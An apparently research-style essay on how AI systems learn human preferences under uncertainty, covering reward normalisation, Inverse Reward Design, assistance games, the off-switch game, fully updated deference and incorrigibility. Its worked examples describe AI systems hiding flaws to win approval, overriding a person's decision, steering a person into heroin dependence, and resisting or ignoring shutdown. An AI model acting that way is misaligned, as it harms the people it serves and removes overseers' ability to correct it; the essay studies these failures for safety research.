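The most obvious normalisation, called range normalisation or the zero-one rule, rescales every hypothesis so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1.

| The AI's action | R_N, rescaled | R_H, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
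| Ordinary help | 1 | 0 |
| Giving heroin | 0 | 1 |

After range normalisation, giving heroin has an expected reward of p and ordinary help has 1 − p, so the threshold for giving heroin rises from 10% to 50%. With only two options, range normalisation picks whichever action the more probable hypothesis favours. A doctor using the same method would withhold antibiotics until meningitis was more likely than not. An AI with a flat prior over R_N and R_H would still have no reason to prefer ordinary help to heroin.

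Philosophers have studied such rules because the same problem arises when someone is uncertain between moral theories. The standard proposal is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which is calculated by multiplying the strength of the reasons for an option under each theory by one's credence (degree of belief) in that theory, then adding up the results. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example in which this goes wrong. Someone has 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, then under this rule the person should almost never lie, even to save billions of lives. The paper calls such theories "fanatical" and proposes a principle of equal say, on which theories with equal credence should have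 equal influence on decisions.

Range normalisation does not achieve this. In another of the paper's examples, Sophie gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism in which no outcome can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one. Range normalisation therefore implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%. This happens because the absolutist theory sorts all options into two groups, so an ordinary lie spans its entire range.

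R_H has a similar shape if it depends only on heroin, since giving heroin then moves the reward from the bottom of its range to the top. A fuller account of what people want has a range that runs from torture to the best possible life. If giving heroin instead of ordinary help lowers the reward by a tenth of that range, heroin has the higher expected reward once the probability of R_H exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. Range normalisation therefore favours hypotheses in which a person is obsessed with one thing, and these also tend to be short.

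The paper recommends variance normalisation, which rescales every theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. One argument is geometric. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With the usual notion of distance, theories with equal variance have equal influence. Another argument is based on voting power. Variance normalisation is the only consistent method under which a tiny increase in credence in any theory improves the outcome by the same amount, judged by that theory's own standard. Different notions of distance and voting power support other methods, including range normalisation, so the recommendation is tentative.

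Equalising variance gives a hypothesis more influence when few of the AI's options include what it rewards. In the heroin case, suppose that the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the fuller account is a tenth of its range, so giving heroin lowers the reward under that account by one standard deviation. If half of the AI's options involve heroin, giving it raises R_H by two standard deviations, and the threshold rises to a third. If only one option in a hundred involves heroin, giving it raises R_H by about ten standard deviations, and the threshold drops back to 9%.

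Armstrong raises a related objection in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Adding an exact copy of an option changes the variance of a utility function but not its maximum or minimum. The variance also changes if the AI can distinguish between situations that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a distant star. Of the five methods he compared, only range normalisation passed all his formal tests, but he still finds it odd that a decision should depend on the difference in utility between a perfect utopia and a perfect dystopia.

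Under either method, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley from a group of people towards a single bystander. The agents acted on two theories, a utilitarian one and a deontological one that mainly penalised harm caused by the agent itself. In one version, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. With variance normalisation, adding this option made the agent do nothing in many situations where it had diverted the trolley before, though it never chose doomsday. The extra option increased the variance of the utilitarian theory more than that of the deontological one, so rescaling shrank the utilitarian preference for saving the larger group.

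The heroin case behaves the same way. If the AI could also burn down the person's house, and this scored −1,000 under both R_N and R_H, the threshold for giving heroin would fall from 50% to 11% with either method. The gap between the fire and the other options would make up most of each range, so rescaling would hardly change the original ratio between the 99 points at stake under R_H and the 11 under R_N.

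Ecoffet and Lehman connect the problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that no deterministic voting rule can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one theory dictates every decision. They also tried Nash voting, which gives each theory the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions and weights those votes by the agent's credence in the theory. The doomsday option did not change this agent's choices. But in a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many lives were at stake on the other side.

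It is also debatable whether reward hypotheses should have equal influence. The paper on statistical normalisation acknowledges the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that some theories may have higher stakes. The objection is stronger when all the hypotheses concern the same person. Some people want one thing far more than other people want anything, and equalising the stakes would hide this from the AI.

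The paper partly addresses this by normalising across all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely they are, so that one decision can matter more than another under a given theory. It also favours this approach because normalising each decision separately can lead to cycles, where an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. But the agent then needs to know roughly where each option ranks among all the options it could ever have.

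A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed giving one dollar the same value under every theory. After some discussion, they concluded that this could go badly wrong for moral uncertainty but was still sensible for learning a person's values. An AI could then ask how much the person would pay for heroin if R_H were true, and how much they would pay to avoid it if R_N were true. This would limit the stakes, because the person has the same budget under both hypotheses. The method breaks down under a hypothesis where money hardly matters to the person, because everything else would then look enormously valuable. The commenter suggested using a broad collection of resources instead of money alone.

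### Choosing for the worst case

Because the stakes are hard to settle, a designer might make the AI cautious instead of having it average over hypotheses. One cautious rule is maximin, which chooses the action whose worst result is best. If R_N and R_H are the only hypotheses, the worst result of ordinary help is 1 and the worst result of giving heroin is −10. The AI would therefore refuse to give heroin, even if R_H had a probability of 99% and heroin were worth a million under it.

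Maximin protects the person here because the harmful action happens to have the worse worst case. We can now add R_D, a hypothesis under which the person cannot bear having someone cook for them or answer their letters, and also dislikes heroin.

| The AI's action | R_N | R_H | R_D | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 1 | 1 | −50 | −50 |
| Giving heroin | −10 | 100 | −10 | −10 |

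The cautious AI now gives heroin, however improbable R_D is. Suppose that R_N has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. An AI that maximises expected reward would choose ordinary help, which has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with −8.9 for heroin. The cautious AI uses maximin, which ignores probabilities, so its safety depends on which hypotheses are on the list. If the list includes every possible reward function, the half-maximal regret bound limits how well any action can do in the worst case.

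Adding a constant to one reward hypothesis can change which action a cautious rule picks, even though it doesn't change which action has the highest average reward. If R_N and R_H are again the only hypotheses, subtracting 100 from R_H makes ordinary help score −99 and heroin 0 under R_H. The worst case is then −99 for ordinary help and −10 for heroin, so the AI gives heroin.

Rewards therefore need a reference point as well as a unit. One solution is to subtract the reward each hypothesis gives to ordinary help from all of that hypothesis's rewards. Ordinary help then scores 0 under all three hypotheses, and giving heroin scores −11 under R_N, 99 under R_H and 40 under R_D. The AI chooses ordinary help, and adding R_D no longer changes that choice. But the AI will now depart from the reference action only if another action is better under every hypothesis. If the person were already receiving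 heroin and the designer took that as the reference, the AI would keep supplying it, because stopping would be worse under R_H.

Another option is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best action. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change regret, so this rule doesn't need a reference point. But on the original payoffs, ordinary help has a regret of 99 if R_H is true, while giving heroin has a regret of only 11 if R_N is true. Under this rule, the AI gives heroin whenever the probability of R_H is above zero.

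### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case planning to a more practical problem. In its example, Alice wants a robot she is designing to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it in places with only grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that works well there. After deployment, the robot comes across lava, which Alice had not considered. If it follows her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

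They have the robot treat the stated reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. The likelihood resembles noisy rationality, with the stated function R̃ as Alice's choice and R* as her true reward function:

P(R̃ | R*) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the expected true reward, measured by R*, when the robot follows R̃ in the environment Alice had in mind. As before, β measures how good she is at choosing. The better the behaviour a function leads to in that environment, the more likely Alice is to state it. Since the environment contained no lava, a function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour. Alice's choice therefore gives no evidence about lava, and the robot's estimate of lava's reward depends on its prior.

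To turn this into a probability, the robot must divide by a sum over all the functions Alice could have written, and it has to solve a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One estimates the sum from a sample of reward functions. The other works out how the robot would behave under the stated function, treats this behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert, and applies inverse reinforcement learning. β is larger when the robot assumes Alice is more skilled.

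The robot draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them. If it maximised expected reward instead, it would plan with the average reward function and make no use of what it had learned about its own uncertainty. It can pick the worst function for the path as a whole or separately at each step. Picking separately is more cautious and proved considerably more robust, because a single function picked for the whole path has to assign low reward to every kind of terrain at once.

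Sampling also makes the rule depend on probabilities it would otherwise ignore. A hypothesis with 1% probability has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of ten and a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. Sample size therefore partly determines which improbable hypotheses the robot guards against, whether these are warnings about lava or something more like R_D.

The robot also needs a reference point, and the researchers compared three. If the starting position scores zero under every reward function, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average conditions of the training environment score zero, it tries to recreate those conditions. The third option compares each path with every other available path. The training average worked best, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend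 on the situation.

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with target, grass, dirt and lava squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava and compared it with the share for a robot that took the stated reward literally.

In the two simpler experiments, the robot could directly detect the type of terrain. One introduced lava, which the stated reward did not cover. The other gave the robot two sensors whose readings matched during training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both experiments, the cautious robot entered lava less often. In the second, it headed for targets that both sensors identified.

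In two harder experiments, the robot had no lava detector. It instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, and the results were much like those of the simpler experiments. In the other, a classifier labelled every square as target, grass or dirt, and the reward depended on the label. Both robots did worse in this version, partly because the classifier could easily label at least one lava square as a target.

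These results show that a cautious robot can avoid a danger its designer forgot, in a small simulated world where a safe route is usually available. The method would help in the heroin case if the designer had tested the AI only on cooking and letters. The value of heroin would then be highly uncertain, and an AI that took its training conditions as the reference would tend to stick to those tasks. But the robot also avoids unfamiliar good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and an AI of this kind might also refuse to give a medicine the person needed. They warn that the method can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a good approximation of the true reward function, and that it assumes designers make random rather than systematic mistakes.

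They expect the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a further reason to keep consulting people. It identifies general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete account of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses, and suggests letting people revise the AI's incentives as it works.

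Even an AI that only maximises expected reward often has reason to ask first. In the original heroin case with p = 20%, giving heroin at once has an expected reward of 12. If the AI could find out for certain which hypothesis was true, it would give heroin only if R_H was true and offer ordinary help otherwise, for an expected reward of 20.8. It should therefore ask whenever asking reduces the reward by less than 8.8, provided that the person's answer settles which hypothesis is true.

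## How updating on behaviour can support a harmful hypothesis

Asking a person what they want protects them only if the AI interprets the answer correctly. If someone dependent on heroin says they want more, the AI has to judge how much this reveals about their preferences, and its prior over reward functions doesn't help with that. Armstrong therefore argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that such a prior is of little use without a bridging assumption that links behaviour to preferences.

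A follow-up, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, describes someone who orders Sichuan hot pot at a restaurant, praises it, recommends it to friends and goes back for more. This is normally good evidence that they like the dish, but it is hardly evidence at all if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks the hot pot himself. The evidence is also weaker, for a different reason, if the owner is their child or a close friend. The person behaves the same way in every case, so the AI has to know how people treat creditors, children and friends before it can learn from this behaviour whether they like the dish.

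### The joint prior

Armstrong points out that if an AI assumes the human knows their reward function and is noisily rational, it also needs a definition of "the human". Without one, brain surgery becomes an acceptable way to learn preferences, because the AI can treat whoever wakes up afterwards as the person it is serving. He also rejects a weaker assumption, that people have a noisy impression of their reward function, because their errors aren't random noise. People are biased and have an imperfect impression of what they want, but saying so doesn't specify the imperfections and biases, or when someone has changed so much that they no longer count as the same person.

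A designer who filled in these details would have a joint prior, meaning a probability for every combination of a reward function R and a policy π:

P(R, π) = P(π | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior over preferences, and P(π | R) is the bridging assumption. Two AIs can have the same P(R) and still reach different conclusions from the same behaviour. Suppose both assign a probability of 5% to R_H, the hypothesis that the person wants heroin. Both also assign a probability of 90% to someone who wants heroin asking for more after a first dose. For someone who doesn't want it, the first AI assigns a probability of 10%. The second accounts for heroin causing dependence, so it assigns 90% in this case too.

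| Reward function and behaviour after a dose | AI that ignores dependence | AI that allows for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| R_H, asks for more | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| R_H, does not ask | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| R_N, asks for more | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| R_N, does not ask | 85.5% | 9.5% |

Suppose an acquaintance gives the person heroin, and the person asks the AI for more. The request eliminates the two rows in which they don't ask. For the first AI, the probability of R_H is now 4.5 / (4.5 + 9.5), or 32%. If it treats a second request as independent evidence of the same strength, the probability rises to 81%. For the second AI, the probability of R_H stays at 5% however many times the person asks.

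With the payoffs used earlier, giving heroin has a higher expected reward than ordinary help once the probability of R_H exceeds 10%. The first AI would therefore have offered ordinary help before the request. After a single request, it gives the drug instead, because the expected reward of doing so is about 25, compared with 1 for ordinary help.

A much smaller mistake in the likelihood could have the same result. To move R_H from 5% to 10%, the request only has to be slightly more than twice as likely under R_H as under R_N. If the AI allows for dependence but puts the probability of a request under R_N at 80% instead of 90%, seven requests in a row will still take R_H past the threshold. More evidence doesn't correct this error, because the AI misreads each new request in the same direction. *Priors Matter* (2025), a paper on deep Q-learning (training a neural network to estimate the long-run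 value of actions), makes the general point that a wrong likelihood can make the posterior wrong even with unlimited data.

Armstrong argues that if the AI can predict that the person would ask for more heroin after a dose, it has to treat this fact about their policy as evidence. In the table, learning that the person would ask has the same effect as hearing them ask, so the first AI could reach 32% before the person had ever touched heroin. If the AI also knows that the person would refuse heroin if asked beforehand, and counts this as equally strong evidence for R_N, the two facts cancel out, but neither hypothesis explains both of them well. Armstrong expects such an AI to turn to compound reward functions, which reward different things in different circumstances. Shah agrees that assuming rationality while updating over all reward functions would probably be unsafe, but disputes that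 an AI playing an assistance game would deliberately steer the evidence.

A commenter on Armstrong's first post distinguished two problems that the heroin case combines. One is that people's actions reflect their values imperfectly. The other is that an AI can damage a person so that their later actions stop reflecting their values at all. This second problem would arise even if the person had been perfectly rational before the damage. The AI would therefore need to know which events make a person's behaviour unreliable as evidence, in addition to having a good account of ordinary human biases.

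Armstrong regards the joint prior as essentially the same as the normative assumptions that he and Mindermann found necessary for separating preferences from mistakes. The row "R_N, asks for more" describes someone who asks for something they don't want. Choosing a probability for that row is partly a factual question about dependence, but it also requires a judgement that the earlier refusal, rather than the later request, expresses what the person wants.

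### Three false assumptions in assistance games

Participants in a colloquium series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) constructed three cases in which an assistance game leads the AI to a wrong conclusion. In each case, the AI has a correct model of the world and gives the best reward function a positive probability. It goes wrong because it updates as though the person were playing the best strategy, even when its own model of the world predicts that they won't. The participants noted that the AI would still move towards the right answer if the person made only random errors or had slight biases, so the failures come from other kinds of irrationality.

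In the first case, the person has circular preferences. Given two options, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Given all three, they choose A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The AI considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, A is worth 0, B is worth 10 and C is worth 5. Under the second, A is worth 0, B is worth 5 and C is worth 10. The AI can present any two options, or all three with a penalty of 1.

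If the person always chose their favourite, presenting B and C would be worth 10, presenting all three 9, and presenting A with one of the others 7.5 on average. The AI therefore presents B and C. The person chooses B, and the AI becomes confident that B is their favourite. If it had presented all three, the person would have chosen C half the time. The AI wrongly assumes that a single fixed ranking explains all of the person's choices, and by leaving out A to avoid a small penalty, it misses the evidence against this assumption.

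In the second case, someone wants to solve a difficult mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The AI could solve the puzzle outright and may know that the person can't, but the rules of the game require it to interpret their behaviour on the false assumption that people can carry out the best plan for getting what they want. When the person gives up, the AI concludes that they never wanted to solve the puzzle. If giving a hint has any downside, the AI's best policy is never to give one.

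In the third case, the AI builds a house, and the person either approves it or has it torn down. The house has an 80% chance of being flawless. The AI can build openly, which leaves any flaws visible, or hide them. Hiding them always works. A rejected house is worth 0. The value of an approved house depends on how the AI built it and on whether the person minds manipulation.

| Approved house | If manipulation is bad | If the person loves manipulation |
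|---|---|---|
| Built openly | 10 | 10 |
| Built manipulatively | −100 | 11 |

The AI assumes that someone who stands to lose 100 from the manipulative house would reject it. If it gives the two hypotheses equal probability, building manipulatively has an expected reward of 5.5, compared with 8 for building openly, so it would build a single house openly. But if it expects to build three or more, it does better to build the first one manipulatively to find out which hypothesis is true. The person can't see the flaws and approves the house. The AI takes this as proof that they love manipulation and builds all the later houses the same way. It draws this conclusion because it assumes that people approve only what is good for them, even when it has hidden the relevant facts.

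A designer could fix each case by giving the AI a more accurate model of the person, but would first have to know which mistake to include in the model. The participants wanted an AI that would notice when people depart from the best strategy and account for this when updating. That again requires a way to decide whether a departure is a mistake or a sign of a different preference.

### Options that the person did not have

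Noisy rationality also requires an assumption about which options the person was choosing from, and designers can easily get this wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes reward inference in general as "highly brittle" when its model of behaviour is wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, test what happens when only the assumed set of options is wrong. The likelihood of a choice depends on all the options the person had, so adding one they never had changes what the choice appears to reveal. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, but the shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging and buys it. If a robot correctly assumes that the shopper noticed only this pack, the purchase has probability 1 under every reward function and gives no evidence about which pack they prefer. If the robot assumes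 they compared both packs, it infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues ran their main experiments in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. A robot starts in the top left corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right. Its reward depends on how much lava it crosses, how long it takes and whether it reaches the goal, which is worth 2. The robot starts with a uniform prior over the weights for lava and time, and this prior includes the true weights. A simulated human then demonstrates the best path available to them, and the robot updates using its own assumption about which paths were available.

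They distinguished five kinds of error and randomly generated six pairs of choice sets for each kind in each grid, giving 24 cases per kind. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the human's real options. Regret can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes makes the robot more confident in the truth.

| The robot's error about the human's options | Could the human demonstrate the best path? | Mean regret |
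|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the human lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the human lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot often did as well as it would have with the right assumption. The first two rows are mirror images, because swapping the human's set with the robot's turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the human would give the same demonstration from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

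The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, with a maximum regret of 24.7. In one example, the human can demonstrate only two poor paths and chooses the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set leaves out the worse path but includes several that are shorter and cross less lava. The human's choice is therefore the worst path in the robot's set. Although the robot's prior included the human's true preferences, it infers that they want to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

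In a fifth grid, the human had a more realistic bias: they considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. This excluded a path that avoided the lava entirely, so the human demonstrated a long route through some of it. The robot assumed the human had considered and rejected the safer path, and its regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. They acknowledge that randomly generated choice sets are unrealistic and that their grids are simple. The experiments show that the error can reverse a preference, but not how often this would happen with real people. An AI would make a similar error about someone in withdrawal if it assumed they could choose to feel well without heroin.

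### Reward functions that the prior leaves out

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a reward function with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the person does. The probabilities of the other hypotheses must still add up to one, so the AI ends up favouring whichever of them best explains the person's behaviour, even if none explains it well. The AI can become very confident in that hypothesis, because Bayes' rule compares these hypotheses only with each other.

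Suppose the person asking for heroin is in pain and would be happier with a safer drug that relieves it. Call this hypothesis R_P. If the AI gives R_P a prior probability of zero, two requests raise R_H to 81%, as before. If it gives R_P a prior of 10%, scales the other two down proportionally and assumes that someone in pain would ask with probability 90%, the same two requests raise R_P to 64% and leave R_H at 29%. The AI can then offer another painkiller and see whether the requests stop. It would have no reason to try this if its prior on R_P were zero.

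*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the same problem with a robot that receives orders and decides whether to follow them. The human's reward is a weighted sum of features of each action, such as its speed or cost, and the robot learns the weights from noisily rational orders. If the prior gives the true weights some probability, the robot's estimate converges on them. The robot eventually does better than one that obeys every order, because it can recognise the human's mistakes.

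In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot that lacked some of the features disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, someone might order a delivery robot to take a longer route because it is quieter. If the robot can only represent preferences about speed and cost, no reward function it considers makes the order sensible, so it treats the order as a mistake. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient and still learned the true weights.

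Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. This is good advice when the planner is fixed, as it was in their experiments. If the robot also has to consider many planners, adding features can bring back the degenerate planner-reward pairs, which fit any set of orders.

Even a list of every possible reward function leaves out the possibility that the person has none. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether they have one. An assistance game represents only the first. When the person with circular preferences chose B over C, the AI could not conclude that neither of its rankings was right.

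### The off-switch game

The person may still be able to stop an AI that has reached a false conclusion. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has reason to let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

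A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Compared with the better of the robot's other two choices, waiting gains it:

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off when the action is good. The second is the harm it would risk by acting without permission. Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable its switch. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, both terms are above zero and the robot strictly prefers to wait.

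This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Once it is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, because the robot gains nothing from correction and may lose something if the human makes a mistake. This is sometimes the right result. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the human has limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

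For a noisy human and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the following formula:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when its uncertainty, multiplied by how closely the human's decisions track U, is greater than the loss it expects from being overruled at random.

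In the heroin case, we can assume that stopping the AI leads to ordinary help, which we value at 0. Giving heroin is then worth 99 if R_H is true and −11 if R_N is true. The table compares acting without permission to waiting for the person's decision, both for a person who always decides correctly and for one who the AI expects will decide wrongly 5% of the time.

| Probability of R_H | Act without permission | Wait, person always right | Wait, person wrong 5% of the time |
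|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no requests) | −5.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 32% (one request) | 24.4 | 31.8 | 29.9 |
| 81% (two requests) | 78.1 | 80.2 | 76.1 |

The AI would still wait after one request, but after two it would override a person it considers 95% reliable. This would be sensible if the 81% were right, but that figure comes entirely from the AI's failure to allow for dependence. The same false bridging assumption therefore leads the AI to favour giving heroin and removes its reason to let the person stop it.

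Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Giving the robot an incentive to wait also reduced this value more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, develops this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched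 off now so that it can learn more and act on it later.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue. If the AI guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want, which may be worth more by the AI's standard than a guess. But the AI would do better still by that standard if it refused to be switched off, found out which of the two is right and then produced it. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, this careful learning doesn't help them.

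The post also reports a reply from Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Russell said an AI could become certain of such a bad utility function only if its prior gave every alternative zero probability. He added that if the prior left out the true function but included one that secured 99.9% of the achievable value, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain, because it will stop investigating once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile. He expects the average of its remaining hypotheses to be far from human values under any updating rule anyone can currently state.

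The heroin case counts against Russell's first reply. R_N started at 95%, but five requests in a row would raise R_H above 99.9% under the likelihoods of the AI that ignores dependence. So an AI with the wrong bridging assumption can become practically certain of a falsehood even if its prior on the truth wasn't zero. Milli and colleagues' convergence result doesn't rule this out, because it requires the robot to have a suitable prior and to be right about how orders depend on preferences.

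Russell's stronger argument was that continuing to observe is also an action people might object to, for instance if the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that people will allow it, the off-switch argument gives the AI a reason to ask. However, the AI must still regard their objection as better evidence than its own estimate. Yudkowsky's concern is about an AI that has learned enough to predict the objection and has already taken it into account. According to the post, the main disagreement is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

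### Errors in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can have the same effect as a bad prior. In its example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ, and they recommend an action to the AI. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the AI's code makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

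The faulty AI values the risky action at 2 or 54, both of which are better than 1, so no recommendation can change its choice. In 5% of cases the AI has the error and θ is 1. The human then loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The human can't receive more than 2 in the other cases, so the expected value is negative whatever they do. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI can decide whether to obey it. The AI is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but it is not uncertain about the faulty part of its code.

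If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI ignores them. The human then receives 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI has an incentive to avoid situations in which the human can give this order, if it can. Rewarding the AI heavily for shutting down makes a working AI shut down too, so the human receives nothing. Carey also considers giving the AI the reward it would have expected from that point if it had not shut down. This works if avoiding the shutdown order is slightly worse for the AI, but fails if avoiding it is even slightly better.

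The earlier theorems about deference don't apply here because they assume the AI has the correct posterior. Carey says that a mistaken prior could easily produce the same failure and argues that designers are unlikely to get every part of such a system right.

Milli and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot follows every order for an initial period and checks how well its model accounts for them. If the model does badly, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. Carey replies that the check can fail if the robot's view of the world is faulty. If the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, it will appear to predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the check and then perform the bad action every time.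 If the good action is shutting down, the robot may ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, along with an AI that has no incentive to remove the module even if the AI's prior and reward function are wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly treats obeying people and preserving their access to the off switch as values in their own right. It also proves that responding to human control and producing a net benefit are logically independent, so an AI with a reliable off switch could still do more harm than good before anyone turned it off.

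## When the AI can steer what it learns

An AI that acts while it is still learning influences the evidence it sees. In the house-building case, the AI hid the flaws and then misread the person's approval. But an AI can also go wrong when it predicts the evidence correctly. Suppose it knows that a person who has never tried heroin will refuse it but will ask for more after a dose. The AI can then choose which answer it receives. With the payoffs used earlier, it gets 1 for helping a person who refuses heroin and 100 for supplying a person who asks for it. If it takes the person's answer as final, it has a reason to give the first dose.

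In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when a learning process creates this kind of incentive. They study an agent that learns its reward function while earning reward, over a single lifetime. This design is useful because a person watching the agent can correct a badly specified reward function once the agent starts to exploit it. But the agent's score then depends on the person's feedback, so the agent can gain by influencing the person.

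### Learning processes in general

In their formal setting, the agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, h. The agent's policy π determines its actions, and the environment μ determines what it observes. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has a prior, ξ, over the possible environments. This prior concerns how the world will respond to the agent. The probabilities of the reward functions come from a separate rule, the learning process ρ, which applies once the history is complete:

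P(R | h, ρ)

This definition is deliberately broad enough to cover both Bayesian updating and an agent that writes a reward function on the ground, reads it and adopts it.

The value of a policy is the reward the agent can expect, measured by whichever reward function it ends up with:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

An agent that maximises V raises it in two ways. Its actions change R(h), the score that each reward function gives to what happened, which is how the designer intends the agent to earn reward. They also change P(R | h, ρ), the weight that each reward function receives.

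### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child, who stands for the AI, asks one parent and accepts the answer without further doubt. The child adopts the reward function R_B if the answer is "banker" and R_D if it is "doctor". Banking is the easier career, so the child gets a reward of 10 under R_B and 1 under R_D, assuming the two functions share a scale. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of the mother's and father's answers.

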